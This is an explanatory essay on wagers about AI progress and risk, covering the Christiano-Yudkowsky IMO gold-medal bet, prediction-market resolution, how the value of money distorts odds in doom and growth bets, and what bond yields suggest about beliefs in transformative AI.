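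Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal. A reader objected that this was far too much and suggested raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed, moved the passage to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, but readers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right.

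The more closely other questions resemble this one, the more 1 bit should change anyone's trust in Christiano and Yudkowsky on them. Christiano thought the resemblance was slight, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and because companies had invested so little in theorem proving that there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

But he thought he would learn a good deal about AI itself from a gold medal. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds. His 25% has to be the average of his probabilities with and without a gold medal, weighted by the 8% and 92% chances he gave those results. Four years without a gold medal should therefore have lowered it only to about 23.7%,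 so for him they would have been almost no evidence that transformative AI was far off.

The bet was also awkward for Christiano because Yudkowsky's view wasn't unusual. One reader believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and another posted 30%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy and he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view. A gold medal would make Yudkowsky look good compared with Christiano, even if hundreds of other researchers would have given a higher probability than either of them.

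### Before the contest or by the end of the year

Google DeepMind's specialised systems came close in 2024. They solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, though some problems took them up to three days. Neither bettor gained credit, because Christiano had said in advance that a silver or bronze medal wouldn't count. He had considered those medals much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%.

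In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. The models worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the olympiad's own graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with the students, because a team's results can depend heavily on the test conditions it chooses. He said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported score unless the method had been made public before the contest.

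By then traders had spent months arguing about what the bet required. Christiano's version required an AI built before the olympiad. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could cover a model finished in December and tested on July's problems. By December the solutions would have been online for months, so a company would have had to prove that its model hadn't trained on them.

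Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a play-money market tied to the exchange. It would settle YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders disagreed about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems early in 2025, if it had never seen them. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Another trader pointed out that the rule favoured YES, because one man's word was enough, and thought nobody could be more than 80% sure how the two would judge a late result. Manifold had also briefly offered the question as a sweepstakes market, but closed that version, explaining that the criteria weren't good enough for one.

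Christiano then explained how he would decide. The company had to choose its system before the contest and couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. Partly correct solutions would earn nothing. If the company didn't disclose how long the system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume the system had exceeded the time limit. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

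He also said that he would probably have given 10% instead of 8% if the deadline for attempting the 2025 problems had been the end of the year. At 10%, a gold medal would have earned Yudkowsky 0.68 bits instead of 1. The ambiguity about the deadline could therefore change the credit for a gold medal by about a third, apart from any effect on who won.

The results came in July, early enough to avoid most of this argument. Both companies announced their scores within days of the contest, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. Manifold settled its market YES. On 12 July, a week before OpenAI's announcement, the market had about 2,900 traders and stood at 45%. Traders had bought YES at above 80% earlier in the year, so the price had moved away from the correct outcome as the contest approached.

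A Polymarket contract with almost the same title resolved the opposite way. It was to pay if any AI won an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025, but its rules named two sources for the decision, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad prize. The Grand Challenge required the winning system to be open-source before the first day of the contest, and OpenAI and Google had used unreleased models. Yudkowsky had rejected the open-source condition in 2021 as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could turn a true prediction into a false one.

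Struct shows about $1 million of trading by 929 people on this Polymarket contract, with YES selling for 0.1 cents in the last trades even though two companies had announced gold-medal scores. A trader who correctly predicted the July 2025 results and bought YES on both exchanges would have won on Manifold but held an almost worthless contract on Polymarket. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on similar authorities, the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. Manifold's play-money version was closer to what most people meant by the question, because the person who had made the prediction could interpret it.

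### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% prediction settled in his favour. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the test, but thought it better to commit to a rule in advance. The rule was to use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would be used instead. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted, and neither company's model solved it.

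The rule mattered more in 2024. Google's system solved problem 6 that year, and one trader on Manifold thought it had been lucky to get a functional equation, a type of algebra problem. Problem 3 was combinatorics, so it replaced problem 6 under Christiano's rule, and the system failed to solve it. If Christiano had simply named problem 6, only the time limit would have kept the prediction from coming true.

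Readers of the original post had disagreed about whether this prediction was less likely to come true than the one about gold. One offered to bet that an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold, because the committee might set a problem that was hard for students but easy for a machine. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought gold much likelier, and the results supported his view.

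Mowshowitz concludes that the overall result was "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. This describes Christiano's reasoning fairly, but it doesn't change the score. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so there was nothing to compare with Christiano's 4%. Even if Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit for being right, compared with the full bit he lost on the gold medal.

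### What the gold medal revealed

Settling the bet didn't require anyone to explain why the models had succeeded. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress in AI, because the year's problems were unusually distributed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team:

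| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. This one had five rated 25 or below and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other contest has had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated as high as 50. The models could solve the problems rated up to 25 but not the one rated 50, so their results don't show how they would do on problems in the wide range between those ratings.

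Earlier systems had solved harder problems than the five that earned the medals. Google's specialised system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. In May 2025 Google announced that a language model had solved one rated 30 from the American national competition. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that anyone could use at the time, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when given four attempts.

Epoch AI credits the new models with greater reliability, since each could submit only one answer per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Greater reliability can substantially raise a system's chance of a medal. A system that solves each of five problems 80% of the time will solve all five in about 33% of contests. If it improves to 95% per problem, it will solve all five in about 77%, even though it still can't solve any problem that was previously beyond it.

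The result also depended on which problems a committee chose, and the same two models could have settled the bet either way. In a typical year, a model that reliably solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would have solved four problems and scored 28 points. That would earn silver in most years, and Yudkowsky would have received nothing. Christiano estimated before the contest that such a performance would win gold in 10–20% of years.

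Epoch AI's argument concerns only what the models could solve, while much of the excitement was about how they had been built. OpenAI said that its model was a general one that had received very little training aimed at the olympiad. Mowshowitz considered this more important than the medal, because methods that work on proofs might also work on other tasks where answers are hard to check. He acknowledged that the public mostly had to take OpenAI's word about how the model was built. The wager had no terms about method, so a specialised theorem prover would have earned Yudkowsky the same bit as a general language model.

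Christiano had expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low gold threshold. He had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. He was wrong about the kind of system and about whether an AI would win gold by 2025, but neither model solved the one hard combinatorics problem of 2025.

Before the contest, he explained his 8% by saying that people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines, and he had competed in the olympiad himself. He also thought that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most, so he was more likely to be wrong about it than about a random question. He said that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. All three could have contributed to a probability that looked too low by 2025,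 but only the last is new information about AI.

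## Wagers whose winnings may lose their value

The value of a dollar to a person can depend on which outcome occurs, which is called the state-dependent value of money. This complicates money bets on large changes from AI. If AI kills everyone, the winner can't spend anything, and if it makes everyone rich, an extra thousand dollars may hardly matter. Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't face this problem in their olympiad bet because they scored it in bits.

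### What odds mix together

Take again the contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Let *p* be the researcher's probability that it will, and let *k* be the value to her of a dollar if AGI arrives, divided by the value of a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys one contract at a price of π, she gains 1 − π dollars with AGI and loses π dollars without it. A small purchase therefore breaks even for her when *pk*(1 − π) = (1 − *p*)π, which gives

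π/(1 − π) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

A bettor's betting odds are her odds on AGI multiplied by *k*, the value of a dollar to her with AGI relative to its value without it. If she thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and a dollar would be worth half as much to her if it did, she will pay only about 11 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives.

*k* depends largely on how rich the event would make the bettor. For example, an engineer and an illustrator might each have $10,000, value money logarithmically and give AGI a 20% chance. The engineer owns shares that would bring her wealth to $40,000 if AGI arrived. A dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to her, so she would pay about 6 cents for the contract. The illustrator expects that AGI would take away commissions and leave him with $5,000. A dollar would then be worth twice as much to him, so he would pay 33 cents for the contract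 as insurance. Someone who read these prices as beliefs would conclude that he thought AGI more than five times as likely as she did.

Small stakes largely remove the distortion from risk aversion, but they don't solve this problem, because AGI would change the engineer's wealth whether she bet or not. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints Kadane and Robert Winkler's 1988 analysis of three ways to elicit a person's probability: scoring rules, promissory notes (which pay a fixed sum if the event happens, like a binary contract) and lotteries. In a lottery, the person compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance, which the experimenter varies until the person is indifferent. All three methods recover her probability if she values money in proportion to the amount. If she doesn't, the lottery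 still works, and the other two work as the payments approach zero, but only if she has no other stake in the event. If she has one, all three can give a wrong answer.

Kadane and colleagues found particularly extreme results in a market at equilibrium, and the logarithmic trader from earlier shows how they can arise. She has $10,000, believes AGI has a 20% chance of arriving, and can buy YES contracts at 10 cents each. Her best purchase is 11,111 contracts for $1,111, which would leave her with $20,000 if AGI arrives and $8,889 if it doesn't. Because she would be richer if AGI arrives, an extra dollar in that outcome is worth only 44% as much to her as an extra dollar in the other. If asked for a fair price now, she will say 10 cents, and so will anyone else who has traded as much as they want, whatever probability they assign to AGI.

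Her choices don't reveal *p* and *k* separately, because only their combination affects which bets she accepts. A person who believes 20% and values a dollar equally in both outcomes will take and refuse the same small bets as one who believes 33% with *k* at one half, or 11% with *k* at 2.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point more precise in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simple version, a dollar will buy 100 yen if AGI arrives and 200 yen if it doesn't, and all payments are made at settlement. A person would exchange a sure 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives, so someone who assumes that dollars keep a constant value infers a probability of 20%. With the same preferences, she would also exchange a sure 33 yen for a bet that pays 100 yen if AGI arrives, so someone who assumes that yen keep a constant value infers 33%. Her choices look consistent in either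 currency, and an onlooker can't tell from them which currency, if either, is equally useful to her in both outcomes. To find out, the onlooker has to know something else about her, such as what she owns, how she earns her living, or what she plans to buy.

### Paying the pessimist first

If AI kills everyone, *k* is zero, because nobody is left to spend the winnings. A pessimist who thought extinction 90% likely would still pay nothing for an ordinary YES contract on it. A prepaid bet avoids this problem because the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays with a premium if extinction does not happen.

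The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, although he would probably be unable to collect. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir owes the money, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

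Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan described the wager as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". What it reveals about the other side depends on how a person in Yudkowsky's position discounts the future. Let *r* be the yearly return, after inflation, that makes him indifferent between money now and money later, and let *p* be his probability that the world ends in time. He expects to repay 200(1 − *p*) dollars, which he values today at 200(1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)¹³. That is less than the $100 he receives if

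*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

If he doesn't discount at all, he needs a probability above 50% that the world won't survive. At a discount rate of 2% a year the threshold is 35%, and at 4% it is 17%. At 5.5% there is no threshold, because he would borrow on these terms even if he were sure the world would survive.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the difference might be that two prominent people were making public predictions. But Yudkowsky added in the same discussion that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had kept winning. So he wanted Caplan's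 winning streak on the side of humanity's survival. The thresholds above apply to someone who takes the bet for the money, and Yudkowsky did not say that was his reason.

Another reader described a bet that is more informative about danger. He wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world was not destroyed. Without discounting, Yudkowsky can expect to gain only if he gives that combination less than a 1% chance. If he also thought such an AI 50% likely, he would have to put the chance of surviving it below 2%. He would not lose this bet merely because AI arrived late, as he would his bet with Caplan.

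### Colbourn's bets

For years nobody else took Caplan's terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has now accepted $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. This bet is far more informative than the one from 2017 because the money doubles in less than four years, an implied return of about 19% a year or more. To expect to profit, someone in Colbourn's position would have to put the probability of the world ending by then at 38% at least if he discounts at 5.5% a year, and at 27% at least if he discounts at 10%.

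Colbourn had already made a much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who wanted to use his winnings to give more to animal-welfare charities. Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* explains that Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. Colbourn thought AGI was no more than five years away and would be about 90% likely to bring doom, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

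Grilo still had to consider whether Colbourn would repay him. He compared the bet with shares, which he expected to return 5% a year after inflation. Over the bet's 3.67 years, €10,000 in shares would grow to about €12,000. To match that, he needed to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe, and he expected to receive about 90%. The risk of not being paid also lowers Caplan's return. If there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs won't pay, the expected repayment falls from $200 to $160, and the return falls from 5.5% a year to 3.7%.

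The lender's risk may also grow when news about AI is alarming, because a pessimist then has more reason to spend everything she has, either on herself or on preventing the disaster. If the disaster doesn't come, she may have nothing left to repay the loan with. One of Caplan's readers made a similar point in 2017, predicting that Caplan would revise his view of Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the risks from AI became clearer.

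A pessimist who makes sure she can repay can lose by betting even if the world ends. If she takes Caplan's $100 and wants to be certain of having $200 in 2030, at a return of 2% a year after inflation she must set aside about $155 today. That leaves her $55 less to spend before 2030 than if she had never bet. She is worse off for betting whether the world ends or she survives to hand over the savings. She would come out ahead only if her return exceeded 5.5% a year, and then she would really be betting on her investments.

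The pessimist gains if she spends the $100 early and repays the optimist from later earnings, which she will need only if the world survives. But then the optimist has to rely on those earnings. If he insists that she put the repayment in escrow (with a third party who holds it until settlement), he is protected, but she no longer has a reason to bet. A house is better security because she can live in it until the deadline, but Colbourn said he had been told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

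An Econlib (2012) post suggested that pessimists could sell "uninsurance" policies, which pay the buyer if no disaster occurs, up to the value of what they own. It noted that policies that pay out on happy events already exist, such as the cover that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, offers for golfers' holes-in-one. An insurer could check a pessimist's finances better than a blogger can, but it would still be lending to someone who expected never to repay, and it would presumably want the same security as any other lender.

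### Fifteen per cent growth

People who bet that AI will make the world rich can expect to be alive to collect if they win. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive economic growth in the United States, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho staked $200,000, for a total of $240,000. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) agrees with Moll but treats both sides as sincere.

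*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) bases the bet on real gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports each quarter. The fast-growth side wins if the figure for any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest value in any quarter up to one year before. Otherwise, Moll and Ho win when the bureau publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034.

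The comparison with a peak rules out recoveries from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then rose to 99 a year later, it would have grown by 16% that year but would still be below its peak. The bettors also specified that only human beings count in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. They left the choice of an arbiter for later.

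Even with such a careful measure, the bet could resolve NO after a huge boom. Growth of 14% a year for seven years would make output per person two and a half times as large, and MacAskill's side would still lose. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed an economic model from the company in which AI takes over nearly all knowledge work. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* reports that annual growth reaches 15% in the model's "extreme" scenario, and stresses that the resulting figure for 2030 is not a prediction. That 15% is growth in the whole economy, not in output per person. If the population grew by 0.5% in the same year, output per person would rise by only 14.4%, and the bet would not pay.

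At 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even at 20% if a dollar is worth the same whether or not the boom comes. With *k* again standing for the value of a dollar in the growth outcome relative to the other, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4*k*):

| Value of a dollar if growth explodes, relative to if it doesn't | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
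| A quarter as much | 50% |
| A tenth as much | 71% |

It isn't obvious which row applies to any of the five. The bet settles as soon as the first qualifying figure appears, when the average American might be only 15% richer than a year earlier. For someone who values money logarithmically, that alone would put *k* at 0.87 and the threshold at about 22%. Someone with a large holding of AI shares might be several times richer by then, so a *k* of a third or a half would be more realistic for her.

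If MacAskill wins, Moll will direct $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The lowest probability at which MacAskill should accept the bet therefore depends on how much good he thinks the charity could do with the money. If he thinks it could do twice as much good in the middle of an AI boom, he could sensibly have accepted with a probability of only 11%. If he thinks it would be too late by then for the charity to achieve much, his threshold would be far above 20%.

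The same uncertainty affects the sceptics. If a dollar is worth half as much to Moll in a boom, he can put the probability of a boom as high as 33% and still expect to gain, because he would be paying out of greater wealth. Someone in Ho's position who owned a lot of AI shares would lose the $200,000 only if those shares had soared, and could then lose it comfortably. So two sides can accept odds of 4 to 1 without one putting the probability above 20% and the other below.

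The terms link every payment to consumer prices, so inflation won't reduce what the winnings can buy. If computers and medicines became much cheaper, the payment would fall in dollars but buy about as much as before. But a winner who already has everything she wants would gain little from $100,000, even if it kept its purchasing power.

The bettors have put no money into escrow. They made three separate bets between named pairs, which they call "an honor commitment backed by reputation". This removes the lock-up cost, since everyone can keep investing until settlement, but each winner depends on one other person being willing and able to pay as much as seven and a half years later. If Albanie thought there was a 10% chance that Ho wouldn't pay, his expected winnings in a boom would fall from $100,000 to $90,000, and his threshold would rise from 20% to about 22%. He also has to allow for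 the possibility that AI kills everyone before the statistics come out. He couldn't collect in that case, so the bet covers only booms that people survive long enough to measure and settle.

### Feast or famine

Caplan's other large bet on AI covers both a boom and a collapse in world output. His opponent, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will transform the world economy but isn't sure whether for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's post *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000.

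At these stakes, Karnofsky breaks even at a probability of 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, if a dollar is always worth the same. But money would probably be worth less to him after a boom and more after a collapse. Suppose a dollar would be worth a quarter as much after a boom and twice as much after a collapse. If he expected only booms, he would need a probability above 44% to accept the bet, and if he expected only collapses, he would need one above 9%. His acceptance could therefore reflect a fairly high probability of a boom or a modest probability of a collapse.

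Caplan's opponent may not receive his winnings after a collapse. Neither man owes any money if either dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is known, and a catastrophe that halved the world's output would be unusually likely to kill one of them or leave Caplan unable to pay. This clause removes much of the financial meaning from this half of the bet, but a backup judge will still name a winner, so there will be a public record of who was right.

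The August bet on American growth defines fast growth more strictly but covers a shorter period. Output can quadruple in twenty years with average growth of only about 7.2% a year, so a steady boom could win Karnofsky his bet without ever meeting MacAskill's terms. Moll and MacAskill use an official series, which might leave out production by AI systems that nobody owns or buys from, but Caplan has promised to count such production even if it happens in space and benefits no human. Caplan is also the judge, which favours him, although Karnofsky only needs him to agree that it is "plausible" that output passed one of the limits. An outsider therefore can't tell what probability their agreed odds imply without guessing how Caplan will rule.

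### Loans, donations and earlier dates

A pessimist who only wants money before the world ends can borrow it from a bank. At 3% a year after inflation, $100 borrowed in 2017 would cost her about $147 to repay in 2030, compared with $200 under Caplan's terms, and she would repay neither if everyone died. So if she can borrow cheaply, she has no financial reason to accept his offer, and we can't infer from her refusal how likely she thinks extinction is. Colbourn, however, said in 2024 that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that the loans he could get against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year.

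Caplan has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 30%. If she borrows $100,000 for four years at 8%, she will owe $136,000 with a 70% chance of having to pay it, so her expected repayment is about $95,000. Her expected gain is under $5,000, and if the world survives, as is likely, she must give up $136,000 of later spending. She might also care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying herself before it, and borrowing to the limit would leave her poorly placed to help if the world lasts longer than she expected.

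Donating the money at once, as Colbourn and Grilo arranged, solves the pessimist's problem of having little time to spend it. The arrangement also reassured Grilo, who thought someone with an altruistic motive was more likely to repay. But whether the terms favour the pessimist then depends on how much good the donation does. Colbourn said $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more to him than $19,000 at the end of 2027. Someone who values a euro donated now at 1.9 euros donated later gains from Grilo's terms if they think the chance of extinction is above about 5%, and someone who values it at more than 2 gains even if they are certain that everyone will survive. Colbourn didn't expect to lose even on the money alone, because he saw about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay and thought his investments would more than double by the deadline. He said his main motive was to show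 publicly how seriously he took the risk.

People can also bet on something that happens before the disaster or the boom, while money is still useful. The blog Strange Loop Canon says that when people who fear AI are asked why they don't act on that fear in the market, a common reply is that they did, by buying Nvidia shares, and got rich. Those shares were a good bet on demand for AI chips, but Nvidia's profits rise when AI sells well, whether or not the technology later turns dangerous, and many of its shareholders expect AI to be perfectly safe.

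An investor who bets on a sudden market reaction also has to get the date nearly right. If she spends 5% of her wealth each year on one-year options that pay off only in a panic about AI, she will lose about 40% of her money over ten years without one. Even if she is right about the danger, she may have much less left to bet by the time other investors see it.

Some people have proposed that pessimists bet on protective policies, such as a national moratorium on new data centres, because they would collect their winnings in a world with better chances of survival. But the value of those winnings would still depend on the outcome, so the price a pessimist would pay could still differ from her probability. Suppose she gives a moratorium a 10% chance and thinks a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it passed. She would pay up to 18 cents for a YES contract worth $1, so the price would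 overstate her probability. Money might instead be worth less to her after a moratorium, if it made further campaigning unnecessary.

People can also bet with work instead of money. One forecaster suggested this because he expected that nothing he could buy would matter after AI passed a point of no return. Colleagues with longer timelines would act for five years as if he were right, and he would then act as if they were right. He would get their help while it was still useful. However, it would be hard to check whether anyone had kept their side of the bargain, and a colleague who became convinced of the danger in the meantime would be doing the work anyway, not because of the bet.

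A bet on an indicator is most like an ordinary bet when the indicator settles soon and doesn't change anyone's wealth very much. For example, a pessimist might give 60% and an optimist 10% to an AI system completing a month-long research project without help by the end of 2028. They could bet at a price between those figures, and both could still use the winnings in 2029. Whether this bet tests their disagreement depends on what they disagree about. If the optimist also says 60%, because he expects the same technology but thinks it will be harmless, they have no reason to bet on this indicator, though the pessimist may put the chance of extinction at 30% and the optimist at one in a million.

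## Bond yields as an indirect bet on transformative AI

People can also bet on AI by deciding how much to save, without a contract, a judge or an opponent. Someone who buys a bond that pays out in 2056 gives up spending now in return for spending then. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how rich the buyer will be in 2056, and on whether anyone will be alive. Some economists have therefore looked at the prices of ordinary government bonds for evidence of beliefs about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

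*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) describes the market for these bonds as one of the most liquid in the world, so two hobbyists can't set the price. Tying up money until an AI contract resolves makes the contract's price harder to read as a probability, but a bond's price largely reflects what investors require for waiting. A wager's odds are also ambiguous because the value of money to the bettors can depend on the outcome, but that dependence is why bonds should respond to AI at all. If people expect a dollar to be of little use to them in 2056, they will pay less today for a bond that delivers one then.

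A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who holds it to the end, and its real yield is that return after inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real yields. If a bond that will pay $100 of today's purchasing power in 30 years costs $44, its real yield is about 2.75%. If demand drops and the price falls to $33, the yield rises to about 3.8%.

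### The interest-rate equation

The standard equation for the real interest rate on a safe loan is

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²σ².

Here ρ is impatience, the yearly return a person wants for waiting even if her circumstances stay the same. The extinction hazard δ is the yearly probability of a disaster after which nobody can use the money. The expected yearly growth rate of her consumption is *g*, and γ, her relative risk aversion, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer. Doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The last term, in which σ is the standard deviation of growth, lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution when they are unsure about the future.

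The table works this out in percentage points, with ρ at 1% and γ at 2:

| | Impatience | Extinction hazard | Growth × risk aversion | Uncertainty | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, give or take 2 points | 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.1 | 4.9% |
| The same, with a 3% yearly risk of extinction | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.1 | 7.9% |
| Growth of 30%, give or take 2 points | 1 | 0 | 60 | −0.1 | 60.9% |
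| Growth of 3%, give or take 10 points | 1 | 0 | 6 | −2.0 | 5.0% |

In the last row, AI raises expected growth by half but makes it much less certain, and the interest rate hardly changes. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters more for longer loans, because an error of one percentage point a year compounds. In Andrews and Farboodi's version of the equation, a one-point uncertainty about long-run growth lowers a 30-year rate by 0.6 points.

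The first row describes a fairly normal economy, yet its 4.9% is well above recent real yields on American bonds. Different values of ρ and γ would fit better, but nobody can observe either directly. The equation is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the level of rates.

### What low rates seem to rule out

Faster growth and a risk of extinction both raise the interest rate in this equation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that investors who expected either one soon would see less reason to save, and long-term real rates would be high. But 30- to 50-year rates were low. The three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect available information.)

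*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic paper that grew out of this post, defines the two scenarios as AI making the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and AI causing human extinction. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for twenty years and then jump to 30%, the 30-year real rate would already be above 20%, given the values in the table.

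Share prices would be a less reliable guide than interest rates. Chow and colleagues explain that extinction risk lowers share prices, while a boom could move them either way because it raises companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. Interest rates should rise in both scenarios, so they are better for detecting that investors expect one of the two, but they can't show which.

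The argument requires that expected growth raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields preceded faster growth. They acknowledge that the data are thin. The American series began in 1999 and the comparison ended in 2022, so the United States has only four yearly observations at the 20-year horizon, and the periods they cover overlap almost entirely. To get more data, they used professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, and found similar results.

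They revised the paper in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the new version finds that medium-term real rates across countries rise with both expected and actual growth, whereas earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. This is good evidence about growth of a few per cent, but applying it to growth of 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

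In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% at the end of March 2026. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it within the normal range and nothing like what would happen if investors were convinced that a transformation was imminent. He also said that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates, so his claim covers only an extreme boom on a short timescale.

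If investors thought an extreme boom was possible but unlikely, the prospect would raise rates only slightly. Suppose they give a 10% chance that AI will make a dollar worthless to them within 30 years, because they will be either dead or immensely rich. A 30-year bond then loses 10% of its value, which raises its yield by only about 0.4 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.4 points. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not generally confident of a transformation, but much weaker evidence that they do not give it a 10% chance.

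### Why investors might expect AI without raising rates

A trader who thinks long-term yields are too low can borrow bonds, sell them, and buy them back after the price falls. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44% of its value. But she benefits much only if other investors come to agree with her before AI is about to kill everyone or make everyone rich, because after that the money would be of little use to her. While she waits, she has to pay the bonds' owners what the bonds would have earned, and she may run out of money before yields rise.

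Savers don't have to trade like this for their beliefs to affect rates. If most people expected to be rich in ten years, they could put less into their pensions. But a few thousand people with unusual views about AI can't affect rates much that way. The size of the market makes the price hard to manipulate, but also hard for a well-informed minority to correct.

A serious fear of extinction should make someone save somewhat less, because any money she has saved will be wasted if the world ends. She might keep saving anyway because her plans matter only if she survives, and this is a sensible reason not to run up ruinous debts.

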